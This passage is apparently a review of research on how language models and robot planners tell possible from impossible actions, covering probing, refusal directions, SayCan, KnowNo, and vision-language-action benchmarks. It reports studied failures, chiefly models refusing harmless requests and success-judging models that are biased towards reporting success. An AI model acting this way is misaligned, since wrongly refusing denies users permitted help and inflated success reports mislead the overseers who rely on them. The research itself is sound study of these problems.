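A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Lepori and colleagues used these numbers as follows:

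1. They gave the model two matched sentences, such as "Someone baked a cake inside an airfryer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer", and recorded the numbers at the final full stop in one layer.
2. They subtracted the numbers for the impossible event from those for the improbable one.
3. They repeated this for many pairs and averaged the differences. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity, which they call a modal difference vector.
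4. To test a new pair, they projected each sentence onto this direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sentence with the higher total counted as the possible one.

In symbols, if p₁, …, pₙ are the lists for the possible sentences and q₁, …, qₙ are those for their impossible partners, then

v = [(p₁ − q₁) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)] / n

and the method gets a new pair right if p · v > q · v.

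Suppose each list had only two numbers. In one pair, the possible sentence has the list (3, 1) and the impossible one has (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). In another, the lists are (5, 4) and (1, 1), a difference of (4, 3). The average difference is (3, 1). If a new pair has the lists (2, 5) and (1, 6), their totals weighted by that average are 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11 and 3 × 1 + 1 × 6 = 9. The first sentence has the higher total, so it counts as possible.

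The researchers calculated a separate direction for every two of the four categories in *Shades of Zero*, using the sentences from that study. To choose the best layer, they repeatedly calculated directions from four-fifths of the sentence pairs and tested them on the rest. They then tested the directions on sentences from other studies, including Kauf and colleagues' sentences about laptops and teachers and the pairs on which Michaelov and colleagues' models had done so badly. Lepori and colleagues classify an event like a brake issuing a ticket as inconceivable, while Michaelov and colleagues call it impossible. A direction calculated from sentences such as "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" therefore had to work for sentences about brakes, even though a brake is a physical object and a sigh is not.

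In models with at least 2 billion parameters, internal activity did distinguish the categories. Averaged over these models, the directions matched or beat sentence probabilities for every two categories they could compare, sometimes by a wide margin. On pairs like the explorer and the brake, the directions reliably identified the possible sentence, while the probabilities favored the impossible one. These five models also appear in Michaelov and colleagues' results, where they got between 17% and 39% of such pairs right.

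Timing may be part of the explanation. Surprisal reflects the probability a model assigns to "brake" before processing the word, whereas Lepori and colleagues took their measurements at the full stop, after the whole sentence. A person who hears about a car and a parking ticket might also half expect the word "brake", and then realise that the sentence makes no sense. Similarly, a model can assign "brake" too high a probability and still correctly classify the sentence as impossible after processing all of it.

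The 2-billion-parameter threshold is approximate. Below it, the directions were less accurate, and probabilities were better at separating probable from inconceivable events. But four of the six smaller models were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so age and training data may explain some of the gap.

### The last distinction to appear

Lepori and colleagues also studied when each distinction became readable, by comparing models of different sizes, successive layers within a model, and copies of a 7-billion-parameter model saved during training. The order was much the same in all three comparisons. Inconceivable events could be distinguished from all others first, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Hu and colleagues had found that surprisal also separated improbable from impossible events late in training.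 Psychologists have found that young children tend to call improbable events impossible, though that doesn't mean children and models learn in the same way.

An assistant needs to tell improbable events from impossible ones to handle unusual instructions. A small or lightly trained model may have learned that soup is heated in a saucepan and can't be heated in a sigh, yet be unable to tell reliably that a tin can would also work but a colander wouldn't.

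The directions also partly captured people's disagreement about borderline events. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used a sentence's projections onto these directions to predict how many people would call the event possible, and tested it on sentences left out of the fitting. For comparison, they made predictions from sentence probability in the same way. The table gives some of their examples for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

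| Someone is about to … | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The sentence probabilities hardly distinguish five hours without sleep from five years, while the directions do, although they still overrate the plausibility of five years. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, but the directions also fit human judgments better than the probabilities did across the three sets.

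### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A difference vector is a simple kind of probe, and a probe can sort sentences correctly by picking up a difference in the model's activity other than the one the researcher had in mind. Kauf and colleagues had trained their own probes to tell plausible from implausible events. When they trained a probe on active sentences and tested it on passive ones, or the reverse, its accuracy fell substantially, and in some late layers it was no better than chance. The probe must have been relying partly on grammatical form. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence worked on both.

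Lepori and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their directions on sentences from other studies, but couldn't remove it. The direction from improbable to impossible was related to people's ratings of how likely the event seemed, how easy it was to imagine, whether the sentence made sense and even how grammatical it was. It may therefore reflect a mixture of things that usually go along with possibility. They also tried directions that capture much of the general variation in a model's activity on ordinary text. One of these did well on pairs like the explorer and the brake but not on the reversed sentences about laptops and teachers, while the difference vectors were the only directions that handled both.

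A model might also contain the information without using it. Lepori and colleagues examined this by steering two small models, which means adding a direction to a model's activity while it writes. The models completed 30 unfinished sentences, such as "Someone fixed the car with a". Without steering, one model's continuations included "hammer and a screwdriver". Steering towards the improbable produced "rubber band" and "piece of wood", towards the impossible produced "broken mirror", and towards the inconceivable produced "smile".

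Steering didn't always work. When the researchers steered the other model towards inconceivable ways to hit a ball, it suggested a bat and a club. Their measure of success was also lenient. They checked whether the steered text had a higher surprisal for the original model, but garbled text would too, and some of the output was garbled. They describe the evidence as preliminary. Even a clean result would show only that steering strongly in this direction can change what a model writes, not that the model uses the direction when it answers a question or draws up a plan.

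The two sets of results are compatible. Michaelov and colleagues showed that base models' predictions can favour an impossible event over an unusual one. Lepori and colleagues showed that some of the same models still contain information that distinguishes the two. This information helps a robot only if the model uses it when choosing a step, or if another program reads it and intervenes.

Judging affordances also requires different knowledge from judging animacy. Anyone who knows that only people issue parking tickets can rule out the brake without thinking about its shape or material. Ruling out a colander for heating soup requires knowing that it has holes and that liquid runs through them. A test for affordances could keep the design that exposed the models' reliance on relatedness but change the sentences. "She heated the soup in a steel helmet" describes an unusual but possible event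 with a word that has little to do with cooking, while "She heated the soup in a colander" describes an impossible event with a word related to cooking. If a model's probabilities favoured the colander while its internal activity favoured the helmet, the findings for explorers and brakes would extend to the uses of objects.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Base models aren't trained to refuse requests, so studying them can't show how a chat assistant gets from recognising a problem to declining. Researchers have studied this step for harmful requests, and the simplest method resembles the one for possibility. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, finds a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activity for 450 harmless prompts from its average for 450 harmful ones. But a well-behaved model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless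 ones, so the subtraction alone can't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal by studying models' mistakes. Chat software adds a few fixed markers between a user's instruction and the model's reply. Models refused far fewer harmful instructions when these markers were missing, which suggested that refusal forms there. The researchers therefore recorded activity at the last token of the instruction and the last of the markers, and examined it for harmful instructions that a model had wrongly accepted and harmless ones that it had wrongly refused. Activity at the end of the instruction reflected whether the request was harmful, while activity at the end of the markers reflected whether the model was going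 to refuse. A model can therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to a model's activity made it refuse harmless requests, so that test couldn't tell the two apart. To create a situation where the directions would have opposite effects, the researchers followed each harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally said "No". Adding the harm direction changed its answer to "Certainly", as if the request had become dangerous, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

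The second half of that result is ambiguous, because refusals also typically begin with "No". When a reader raised a similar point, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may just make the model produce refusal words and might not represent a decision to decline. The switch to "Certainly" is harder to explain this way, since a direction that only encouraged refusal words would not cause it.

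The harm direction also needs careful checking, because it may partly track punctuation rather than danger. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the end of the instruction in models from 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the instruction's final token could explain the reading. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiment is some evidence against this explanation in the models they studied, because steering along a direction that only recorded the final token would be unlikely to change a model's answer about harm.

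Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies requests by the model's internal activity rather than its response. On harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, the version for Qwen2 was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen requests. *HARC* (2026) describes further training that links a model's harm and refusal directions, so that recognising harm leads more dependably to refusal. But if a model wrongly represents cooking in a tin can as harmful, this link would make it more likely to refuse the camper's request.

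It is unclear whether these findings apply to kitchen accidents. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. A harm direction calculated from requests for help with crimes might not detect the danger in a request to heat soup in a sealed jar, where the user intends no harm. One test would be to compare the readings along that direction for sealed and open jars.

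## Planners that check whether a robot can perform an action

Even a language model that could always tell a tin can from a colander could not learn from text what a particular robot can do at a particular moment. The can may be out of reach, or the robot's gripper may already be full. In 2022, robotics researchers at Google proposed using a language model to assess which action would be useful and a separate program, trained on a robot's attempts at each action, to estimate which one is likely to work.

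### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a planner for a mobile robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper. The robot has a fixed list of skills, which are short actions with text labels such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". If someone says they have spilled a drink, a language model alone might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't help a robot without one. SayCan instead computes the probability that the language model would give each label on the list as the next step of a plan.

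The other score comes from a value function, a network that takes the current camera image and a skill's label and estimates the reward the robot can expect. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 if it didn't, so the expected reward is the probability of success. "Pick up the apple" gets a high score when an apple is in front of the robot and a low one in an empty corridor.

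SayCan multiplies the two scores:

P(skill advances the instruction) ∝ P(label | instruction) × P(success | current state, label)

The formula assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress, and that a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability the language model assigned to its label. The robot performs the skill with the highest product, adds its label to the plan and scores the whole list again, repeating this until "done" scores highest.

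Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged whether each plan would achieve what the instruction asked. The table compares the full system with two versions that lack the value function.

| How the system chose skills | Correct plans, all 101 instructions | Correct plans, 11 instructions that test awareness of the current state |
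|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 84% | 64% |
| Language model's score only | 67% | 18% |
| Language model writes a plan, and software swaps each step for the most similar skill | 74% | 36% |

Adding the value function to the language model's score cut planning errors by about half, from 33% to 16%. It helped most with instructions like "put the coke on the counter", where the right next step depends on whether the robot is already holding the can. The planner produced correct plans for 64% of these instructions with the value function and 18% without it, but the sample was small: seven and two of 11 instructions.

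The robot completed 74% of the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real office kitchen. The comparison without the value function covers only plans, so it is unclear how much the value function improved what the robot did. Errors in the value function accounted for 35% of the system's failures. It was also slightly mismatched to the robot, since it came from reinforcement learning, but Ahn and colleagues moved the arm with a different network, trained to imitate demonstrations, because that network succeeded more often.

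### When the easy action is the dangerous one

Suppose somebody asks a SayCan robot for hot soup, and it has three relevant skills. The numbers are invented.

| Skill | Useful | Likely to succeed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the sealed jar in the microwave | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Heat the soup in a saucepan on the stove | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Heat the soup in a colander | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

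The language model alone would have chosen the saucepan, which is safe. The success score, which is meant to keep the robot's plans realistic, correctly eliminates the colander. But it also puts the jar, a dangerous choice, ahead of the saucepan, because a gripper can move a jar and press a button more reliably than it can pour soup into a pan.

The score of 0.9 is correct if "success" means that the microwave is running with the jar inside. Labelers could count a burst jar as a failure, but a training attempt ends when the robot finishes the skill, and the jar may burst a minute later. The value function would also need examples of bursting jars, which nobody wants to collect in a real kitchen. A separate estimate of harm would be more direct. If the chance of avoiding harm were 0.1 for the jar and 0.95 for the saucepan, multiplying their overall scores by these chances would give 0.036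 and 0.285, so the planner would choose the saucepan.

Even the colander is ruled out only because the example treats heating soup in it as one skill. If the robot has smaller skills, such as picking up the colander, putting it on the stove and pouring the soup, each may be likely to succeed. The plan fails because of how the steps combine, but SayCan scores each step separately. It also selects the skill with the highest product, however low, so a robot with no good option will take a bad one unless "done" scores higher.

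### Noticing that a step has failed

SayCan estimates the chance of success before each step, but its language model gets no feedback on whether the step worked. If the robot drops a can, its plan still lists "pick up the can" as a completed step. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia et al., 2022) adds short text reports to the language model's prompt after every action, such as whether the action worked and which objects are visible.

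They compared the systems over 120 trials in a real kitchen and deliberately made the robot's skills fail in some of them. SayCan completed 30.8% of its tasks. Reports of success or failure raised this to 48.7%, and adding lists of visible objects raised it to 60.4%. The gain was largest in the trials with deliberate failures, where SayCan completed none of the drawer tasks and the version with success reports completed 44.4%. However, people supplied the lists of objects, so the 60.4% doesn't show what a fully automatic system would have achieved.

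A planner can also use feedback to account for the robot's physical limits. Huang and colleagues asked a robot to put any two blocks in a purple bowl, but made the purple block too heavy to lift. The robot tried to lift it and failed. After a hint that the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter one, and the robot finished the task. However, the planner didn't always use feedback well, and sometimes proposed actions with objects that weren't there.

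A robot can find out whether it can move a heavy block by trying, since a failed attempt does little harm. If it is unsure whether it can handle a sealed jar, it needs to ask before it acts, because the first failed attempt would already be an accident.

### Deciding when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" with a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, has a language model draft four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gets the model's probability for each of the five. It discards the options with low probabilities. The robot carries out the remaining option, or asks a person to choose if several remain.

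The difficulty is where to set the cut-off, since a language model can be confidently wrong. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that works as follows:

1. Collect N practice scenarios and have a person mark the correct option in each.
2. For each scenario, subtract the probability the model gave the correct option from 1. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate, ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
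4. In a new scenario, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose there are nine practice scenarios with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and a failure rate of 20% is acceptable. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.70, and the cut-off is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl is above the cut-off, so the robot goes ahead with that one.

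The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new scenario is drawn in the same way as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among theirs. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than q, in which case the robot keeps the correct option. This holds however poor the language model is, but a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E regardless of their content, KnowNo still met its target but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

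The 80% in this example is an average over possible sets of practice scenarios, and an unlucky set could give a worse rate. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and adjusted the cut-off so that the target would hold for 99% of such sets. For tasks with several steps, they scored each sequence by the model's lowest confidence at any step.

In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%. A version that never asked for help did so 62% of the time. But the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee assumes that it can physically carry out the plan it chooses. The guarantee also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly and that the text given to the language model describes everything relevant in the scene. It no longer applies if, for example, the text mentions a jar but not its lid.

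Even if all the assumptions held, the guarantee would only cover the average over all scenarios. If one request in a hundred involved a sealed jar, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet a target of 85%. KnowNo also counts all errors equally, whereas Derner's rule makes the robot more cautious when a mistake would be serious.

Asking which option a person prefers is of little use if the robot can't do any of them. In *CLARA*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2023) try to distinguish ambiguous commands from infeasible ones. One of their examples is "he looks tired, can you help him?" A cooking robot can make coffee, a massage robot needs more information, and a cleaning robot can't help.

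CLARA gives a language model the same command 15 times, changing the worked examples in the prompt and the order of the listed objects. If the answers stay much the same, it classifies the command as clear. If they vary a lot, as when "pick a block" produces a yellow block, then a red one, then a blue one, it adds a description of what the robot can do to the prompt and has the model judge whether the robot could carry out the command. CLARA classifies the command as infeasible if the answer is no; otherwise it classifies the command as ambiguous, and the model writes a question for the user. With the best of three language models, all now obsolete, CLARA classified 71% of commands correctly, compared with 53% for the better of two simpler methods.

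CLARA considers feasibility only when the answers vary, so it can miss a command that the robot can't carry out. If a model responded to "heat the soup in a colander" with the same useless plan all 15 times, CLARA would treat the command as clear. It could miss the problem with the sealed jar in the same way.

### Learning what objects do by pushing them

SayCan's value function learned affordances from attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures. In *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations* (2022), Merullo, Eickhoff and colleagues asked whether a network could learn them without labels, only from how objects move. They used a physics simulator to push or throw 39 objects, one at a time, across an empty room, and trained networks to predict where each object would go next.

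They then trained probes to predict six affordances from the networks' internal activity, including whether an object can roll, bounce, be stacked or contain things, and tested them on objects left out of training. The probes did better than chance on all six, even though the networks' training data never showed objects being stacked or put inside one another. A network given each object's 3D position and pictures of it beat one trained on ordinary video by 4 to 11 percentage points.

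Learning to predict movement explains only part of this. An untrained network given three-dimensional positions also beat the one that learned from video, so much of the advantage came from the form of the data. The probes may also have relied on shape. Boxes tumble in a distinctive way and are easy to stack, so a probe can identify stackable objects from how they tumble without any information about stacking. A colander and a mixing bowl of the same size and weight might tumble almost identically, and then finding out which one holds soup would require looking for holes or pouring something in.

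### Affordances in current robot models

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER models do much of this with a single vision-language model. "ER" stands for embodied reasoning, which *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) defines as knowledge of the physical world that includes intuitive physics, causality and affordances. The first version, described in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), represents an affordance as a point in an image. When asked where to grasp a mug, it marks a point on the image. It can also mark where to put the mug down or sketch a path for the gripper.

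A point is more specific than SayCan's score because it shows where the robot should put its gripper, but it doesn't include the probability that the grasp will work. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that version 1.5 had the highest average, just over 60, on 15 tests of embodied reasoning, ahead of GPT-5. Many of those tests concern pointing and spatial relations, so a high average doesn't establish that a model can predict which grasps will hold. *BOP-Ask* (2026), a large dataset about interactions between objects, lists grasp feasibility among the things missing from earlier training data.

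Developers can also tell a model about a robot's limits in words. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models rules such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", showed them a picture and asked them to point to the objects that the robot could handle. Across 164 pairs of rules and pictures, models broke the rules 38.6% to 75% of the time, and the best models had particular trouble with the shape and type of the gripper. In one example, the robot had a simple clamp and could not lift objects whose off-centre weight would make them swing out of it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to grip.

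Jindal and colleagues considerably reduced how often Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 broke the rules by training it on 200 further examples in which the model lists every object in the picture, marks whether each one satisfies the rule, and only then points. After this training, it broke the rules less often than any other model they tested. A model could get a perfect score on this measure by never pointing at anything, but the training had no significant effect on how accurately the model pointed, so the improvement probably didn't come just from pointing less often.

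The latest version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, came out in July 2026. It plans the steps of a task and calls a VLA to make each movement, while watching video to monitor progress. This automates the kind of feedback that people partly supplied in Inner Monologue. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it finds the moment of a key event, such as the point to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. It is worse at judging how much of a task is complete. It placed video frames in the correct one of five bands, from just started to nearly finished, 57.4% of the time, still better than competing models.

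Google has also begun to test whether its planners recognise what a robot can't do. Parada (2026) announced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It measures whether a model can predict that a task is impossible, refuse unsafe calls to the robot's tools and ask a person for help when it is unsure. The announcement doesn't include the scores, which are left for a separate safety report. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

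Some newer planners no longer need a list of skills. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026), a survey of robots controlled by general-purpose models, describes an experiment in which restricting a model to ready-made skills raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 11% to 63%, but lowered that of the more capable GPT-6 Astra from 92% to 61%. Letting Astra choose when to use the skills recovered most of the loss. SayCan could estimate a skill's chance of success because it had a fixed set of skills and a value function trained on them. A planner that makes up its own movements may do better without such a list, but it has no record of past attempts from which to estimate whether a new movement will work.

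For named skills, the survey recommends a "capability contract", a written record of what must be true before the robot starts, what should change, how long the skill may take and what state it leaves behind. This is close to a list of affordances for one robot. A contract can also include facts that a success rate leaves out. For example, the contract for a microwave skill could require an open container. A program could then reject the sealed jar before the robot moved, provided that something had detected the lid.

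Other checks happen during or after an action. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists systems that use rules, code or a second model to detect broken constraints, then stop the robot or make a new plan. But *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites evidence that models used to judge whether a task has succeeded are biased towards reporting success.

The survey also recommends enforcing hard limits on force and speed in the low-level controls, so they hold even if the planner fails. These limits would stop an arm that was about to hit someone, but not one that gently placed a sealed jar in a microwave. Better planning hasn't removed the need for such safeguards. When *LEASH* (2026) tested six models as robot controllers in situations designed to be risky, the rate of harm ranged from 9% to 77%.

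## How robots respond to instructions they cannot carry out

When a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) doesn't carry out an impossible instruction, it may have refused, tried and failed, or moved as it would have under any instruction. Researchers need to check the last possibility first, because a robot whose movements don't depend on its instructions cannot respond to an impossible one.

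### Does the instruction make any difference?

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model on camera images without instructions and tested it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that had the instructions. The instructions added so little because the model could infer the task from the scene. People who collect robot training data usually record one task many times in one setting, so a cabinet in view almost always means the robot should open it.

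Lian and colleagues use information theory to explain why a model trained on such data has little reason to learn from the words. Let v be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Given the image, the information that the instruction and the action share has an upper limit:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the entropy of the instruction given the image, which measures how uncertain someone who saw only the image would be about the instruction. If every scene goes with a single task, H is 0 and the instruction adds no information. If ten tasks are equally common in the same scene, H is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a model that ignored the instruction would pick the right task about one time in ten.

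Their second experiment fits this closely. It used LIBERO, a popular set of 40 simulated tasks in four groups. In three groups, each scene has one task, and the image-only model succeeded between 86.0% and 99.6% of the time. In the fourth, ten tasks share a scene, and the image-only model succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the model with instructions.

A high score for an image-only model shows that the images were enough, but it doesn't show that an ordinary VLA ignores its instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly by removing the instructions from three VLAs that had learned LIBERO's tasks with them. A further test, LIBERO-CF, kept LIBERO's scene layouts but asked for a different task that was also feasible. The table gives average success rates.

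| Model | Trained task, with instruction | Trained task, no instruction | Asked for a new task: does the new one | Asked for a new task: does the trained one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

New tasks can require unfamiliar movements, so Fang and colleagues also counted how often the gripper touched the right object, whether or not it finished the task. π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the object from its training task in 65.6%. The familiar object seems to draw the models away from the requested one. When the researchers removed it from one group of scenes and gave the same instructions, the three models' average success rate rose from 20% to 40%.

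They also propose a remedy that leaves the VLA itself unchanged. At each moment the software calculates one movement with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

movement = without + ω × (with − without)

Suppose the arm would move 10 cm left, towards the familiar object, without the instruction, and 4 cm left with it. The instruction has shifted the movement 6 cm to the right, and the method multiplies this shift by ω. If ω is 1.5, the value used for π0.5, the arm moves only 1 cm left. If ω is 3, the value used for OpenVLA-OFT, it moves 8 cm right. Larger values make the robot clumsy because they exaggerate every small difference between the two movements. The better of two versions of this method raised π0.5's success on new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut its completion of the trained task from 60.9% to 36.2%.

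Every instruction in LIBERO-CF was feasible, so these failures come from robots ignoring the instructions rather than misunderstanding what objects can be used for. Giving language more influence over a robot's actions wouldn't help it judge whether an instruction is feasible. If someone asked for soup heated in a colander, the added influence would make the robot more likely to reach for the colander.

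### Anything except the knife

A VLA can also follow part of an instruction but miss the word that reverses its meaning. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that hands over the knife when asked for any tool except the knife. The paper's benchmark, NegaBench, has ten simulated scenarios with paired positive and negated instructions, such as placing the fries on the plate and placing any food there except the chips. After training on only the positive instructions, π0.5 succeeded on 92.8% of them and 2.6% of the negated ones.

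A robot that picked objects at random would presumably choose a permitted one fairly often, so a score as low as 2.6% suggests that naming an object makes the robot more likely to pick it, even when the instruction excludes it. In LIBERO-CF, the same model often ignored the object named in the instruction. One likely reason for the difference is that NegaBench's scenes offer several trained tasks, so the model had to learn to use the names.

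Li and colleagues tested how the instruction affects the robot's movements by blocking parts of the model from using it. When the part that generates movements could not access the instruction directly, the movements hardly changed. When the image representations could not draw on the instruction, the robot no longer distinguished between a permitted object and the excluded one. In this model, the instruction therefore works mainly by changing how the model represents the image.

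One remedy is to pair each negated instruction with a positive one that satisfies it, such as "place the hamburger on the plate", and train a few added layers until the negated instruction produces internal activity similar to that of the positive one. This requires no new robot demonstrations. π0.5's success on negated instructions rose to 88.5%, and its score on positive ones stayed at 92.5%. On a real robot arm doing five household tasks, success with negated instructions rose from 12.4% to 88.8%. But the method adapts a model to a given set of negated instructions, so these scores don't establish that the model can understand "except" in a new sentence.

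### Impossible instructions paired with possible ones

NegaBench's instructions can also be carried out. Hou and colleagues built ConflictVLA-Bench to study instructions that no robot could satisfy. They altered the instructions for LIBERO's 40 tasks but left the scenes unchanged. This produced 1,413 conflicts, some with a single fault and others with several spread over a longer task. Eight publicly released VLAs attempted each one from five starting positions, with and without an added warning to check the instruction first. Each model completed 14,130 of these rollouts, plus 400 with valid instructions for comparison.

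There are four kinds of conflict. The table gives an invented kitchen example of each and shows how often the models completed the *original* task, without the added warning.

| What is wrong | Example | Average of eight models | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction contradicts itself | Put the jar on the shelf and leave it on the table | 69.9% | 93.8% |
| An object is missing | Pick up the jar, when there is no jar | 64.3% | 76.8% |
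| A description is false | Pick up the jar to the left of the plate, when it is on the right | 51.0% | 79.4% |
| The object does not afford the action | Put the saucepan inside the jar | 46.6% | 59.0% |

π0.5 completed the original task 94.5% of the time when the instruction was valid and 77.2% of the time across all four kinds of invalid instruction. That was the smallest fall among the eight models. OpenVLA had the largest, from 78.7% to 22.5%.

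These percentages reflect the robot doing the ordinary task that the instruction described before Hou and colleagues changed it, not an impossible one. It is unlikely that π0.5 was repairing the instructions, like a cook who hears "colander" and reaches for a saucepan. In LIBERO-CF, it also reverted to the trained task in 60.9% of trials when the new request was sensible and needed no repair. The simplest explanation is that the altered words often had too little influence to change what the robot did.

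Only the last row of the table concerns affordances. Its average success rate is the lowest, 45.0 percentage points below the rate for valid instructions. This may be because the models attempt the impossible action, rather than because they are sensitive to what objects can do. All the objects are present in these conflicts, so a model that follows the words can go to the named object and try to act on it, which stops it from completing the original task. When an object is missing, the model has nothing new to reach for. For every kind of conflict, the models' movements were on average only 10.6% to 12.7% weaker than normal, so the arms generally kept moving whatever was wrong with the instruction.

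Which type of instruction is harder also varies by model. π0-FAST, a relative of π0, completed the original task in 68.6% of cases when the instruction contained a false description and in 20.8% when it asked for a nonafforded action. For GR00T N1.7, a robot model from Nvidia, the figures were 44.8% and 50.0%.

### Failing is not refusing

OpenVLA's low score of 22.5% could reflect either caution or Failed Persistence. To distinguish them, Hou and colleagues compare each conflict rollout with the same model's valid rollout from the same starting position. To exclude plain incompetence, they use only pairs where the model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the impossible one.

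Their first measure is how far the gripper approached the object it would have handled in the original task:

approach = distance closed with the impossible instruction / distance closed with the valid one

Suppose the gripper starts 40 cm from a jar. With the valid instruction, it gets within 2 cm of the jar, moving 38 cm closer. With the impossible one, it gets within 12 cm, moving 28 cm closer. The ratio is 28/38, or about 74%. Any ratio above 100% counts as 100%.

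The second measure compares the two paths. The software matches up points along them, finds the average gap D, and calculates

similarity = e^(−D / 10 cm)

Identical paths score 100%, and paths with an average gap of 2 cm score 82%. The third measure is how much weaker the arm's movements were than in the valid rollout, and an arm that stayed still scores 100%. The table shows the averages for four of the models when they failed.

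| Model | Share of pairs failed | Approach to the original object | Similarity over the first 20 actions | Reduction in movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.7% | 68.7% | 76.1% | 37.0% |
| π0-FAST | 50.2% | 74.1% | 84.5% | 17.8% |
| VLA-JEPA | 30.5% | 67.4% | 73.4% | 32.0% |
| π0.5 | 23.0% | 58.6% | 65.3% | 19.2% |

On average, these robots covered well over half the usual distance to the object and moved with most of their usual vigour, whereas a robot that had refused would have stayed away from the object and moved little. In the top quarter of each model's failures, the gripper completed at least about 90% of its normal approach, so it nearly reached an object it would have handled in the original task. Other failures looked quite different, and Hou and colleagues don't claim that every failure was persistence.

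The similarity of the first 20 actions is the weakest of these measures. Both rollouts start from the same position, and an arm can't get far in 20 small steps. If the valid rollout began slowly, even an arm that never moved would score high. The approach ratio and the reduction in movement are better evidence, because a motionless arm would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

Even a motionless arm wouldn't prove that the model had recognised the problem, because unfamiliar wording might stop a robot whether or not the request makes sense. Researchers could check this by adding a third rollout to each pair, with an instruction that is equally unfamiliar but feasible, like those in LIBERO-CF. If the robot stopped for the impossible request but attempted the feasible one, that would be much better evidence of refusal.

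A robot that keeps acting on an instruction it cannot carry out may still contain an internal signal that something is wrong. Similarly, some language models' internal activity distinguishes impossible events from possible ones even when their word probabilities favour the impossible ones. ConflictVLA-Bench records what the arm does, and Hou and colleagues say that it doesn't reveal what the model understood. To find out, researchers would have to probe the model's internal activity during the rollout.

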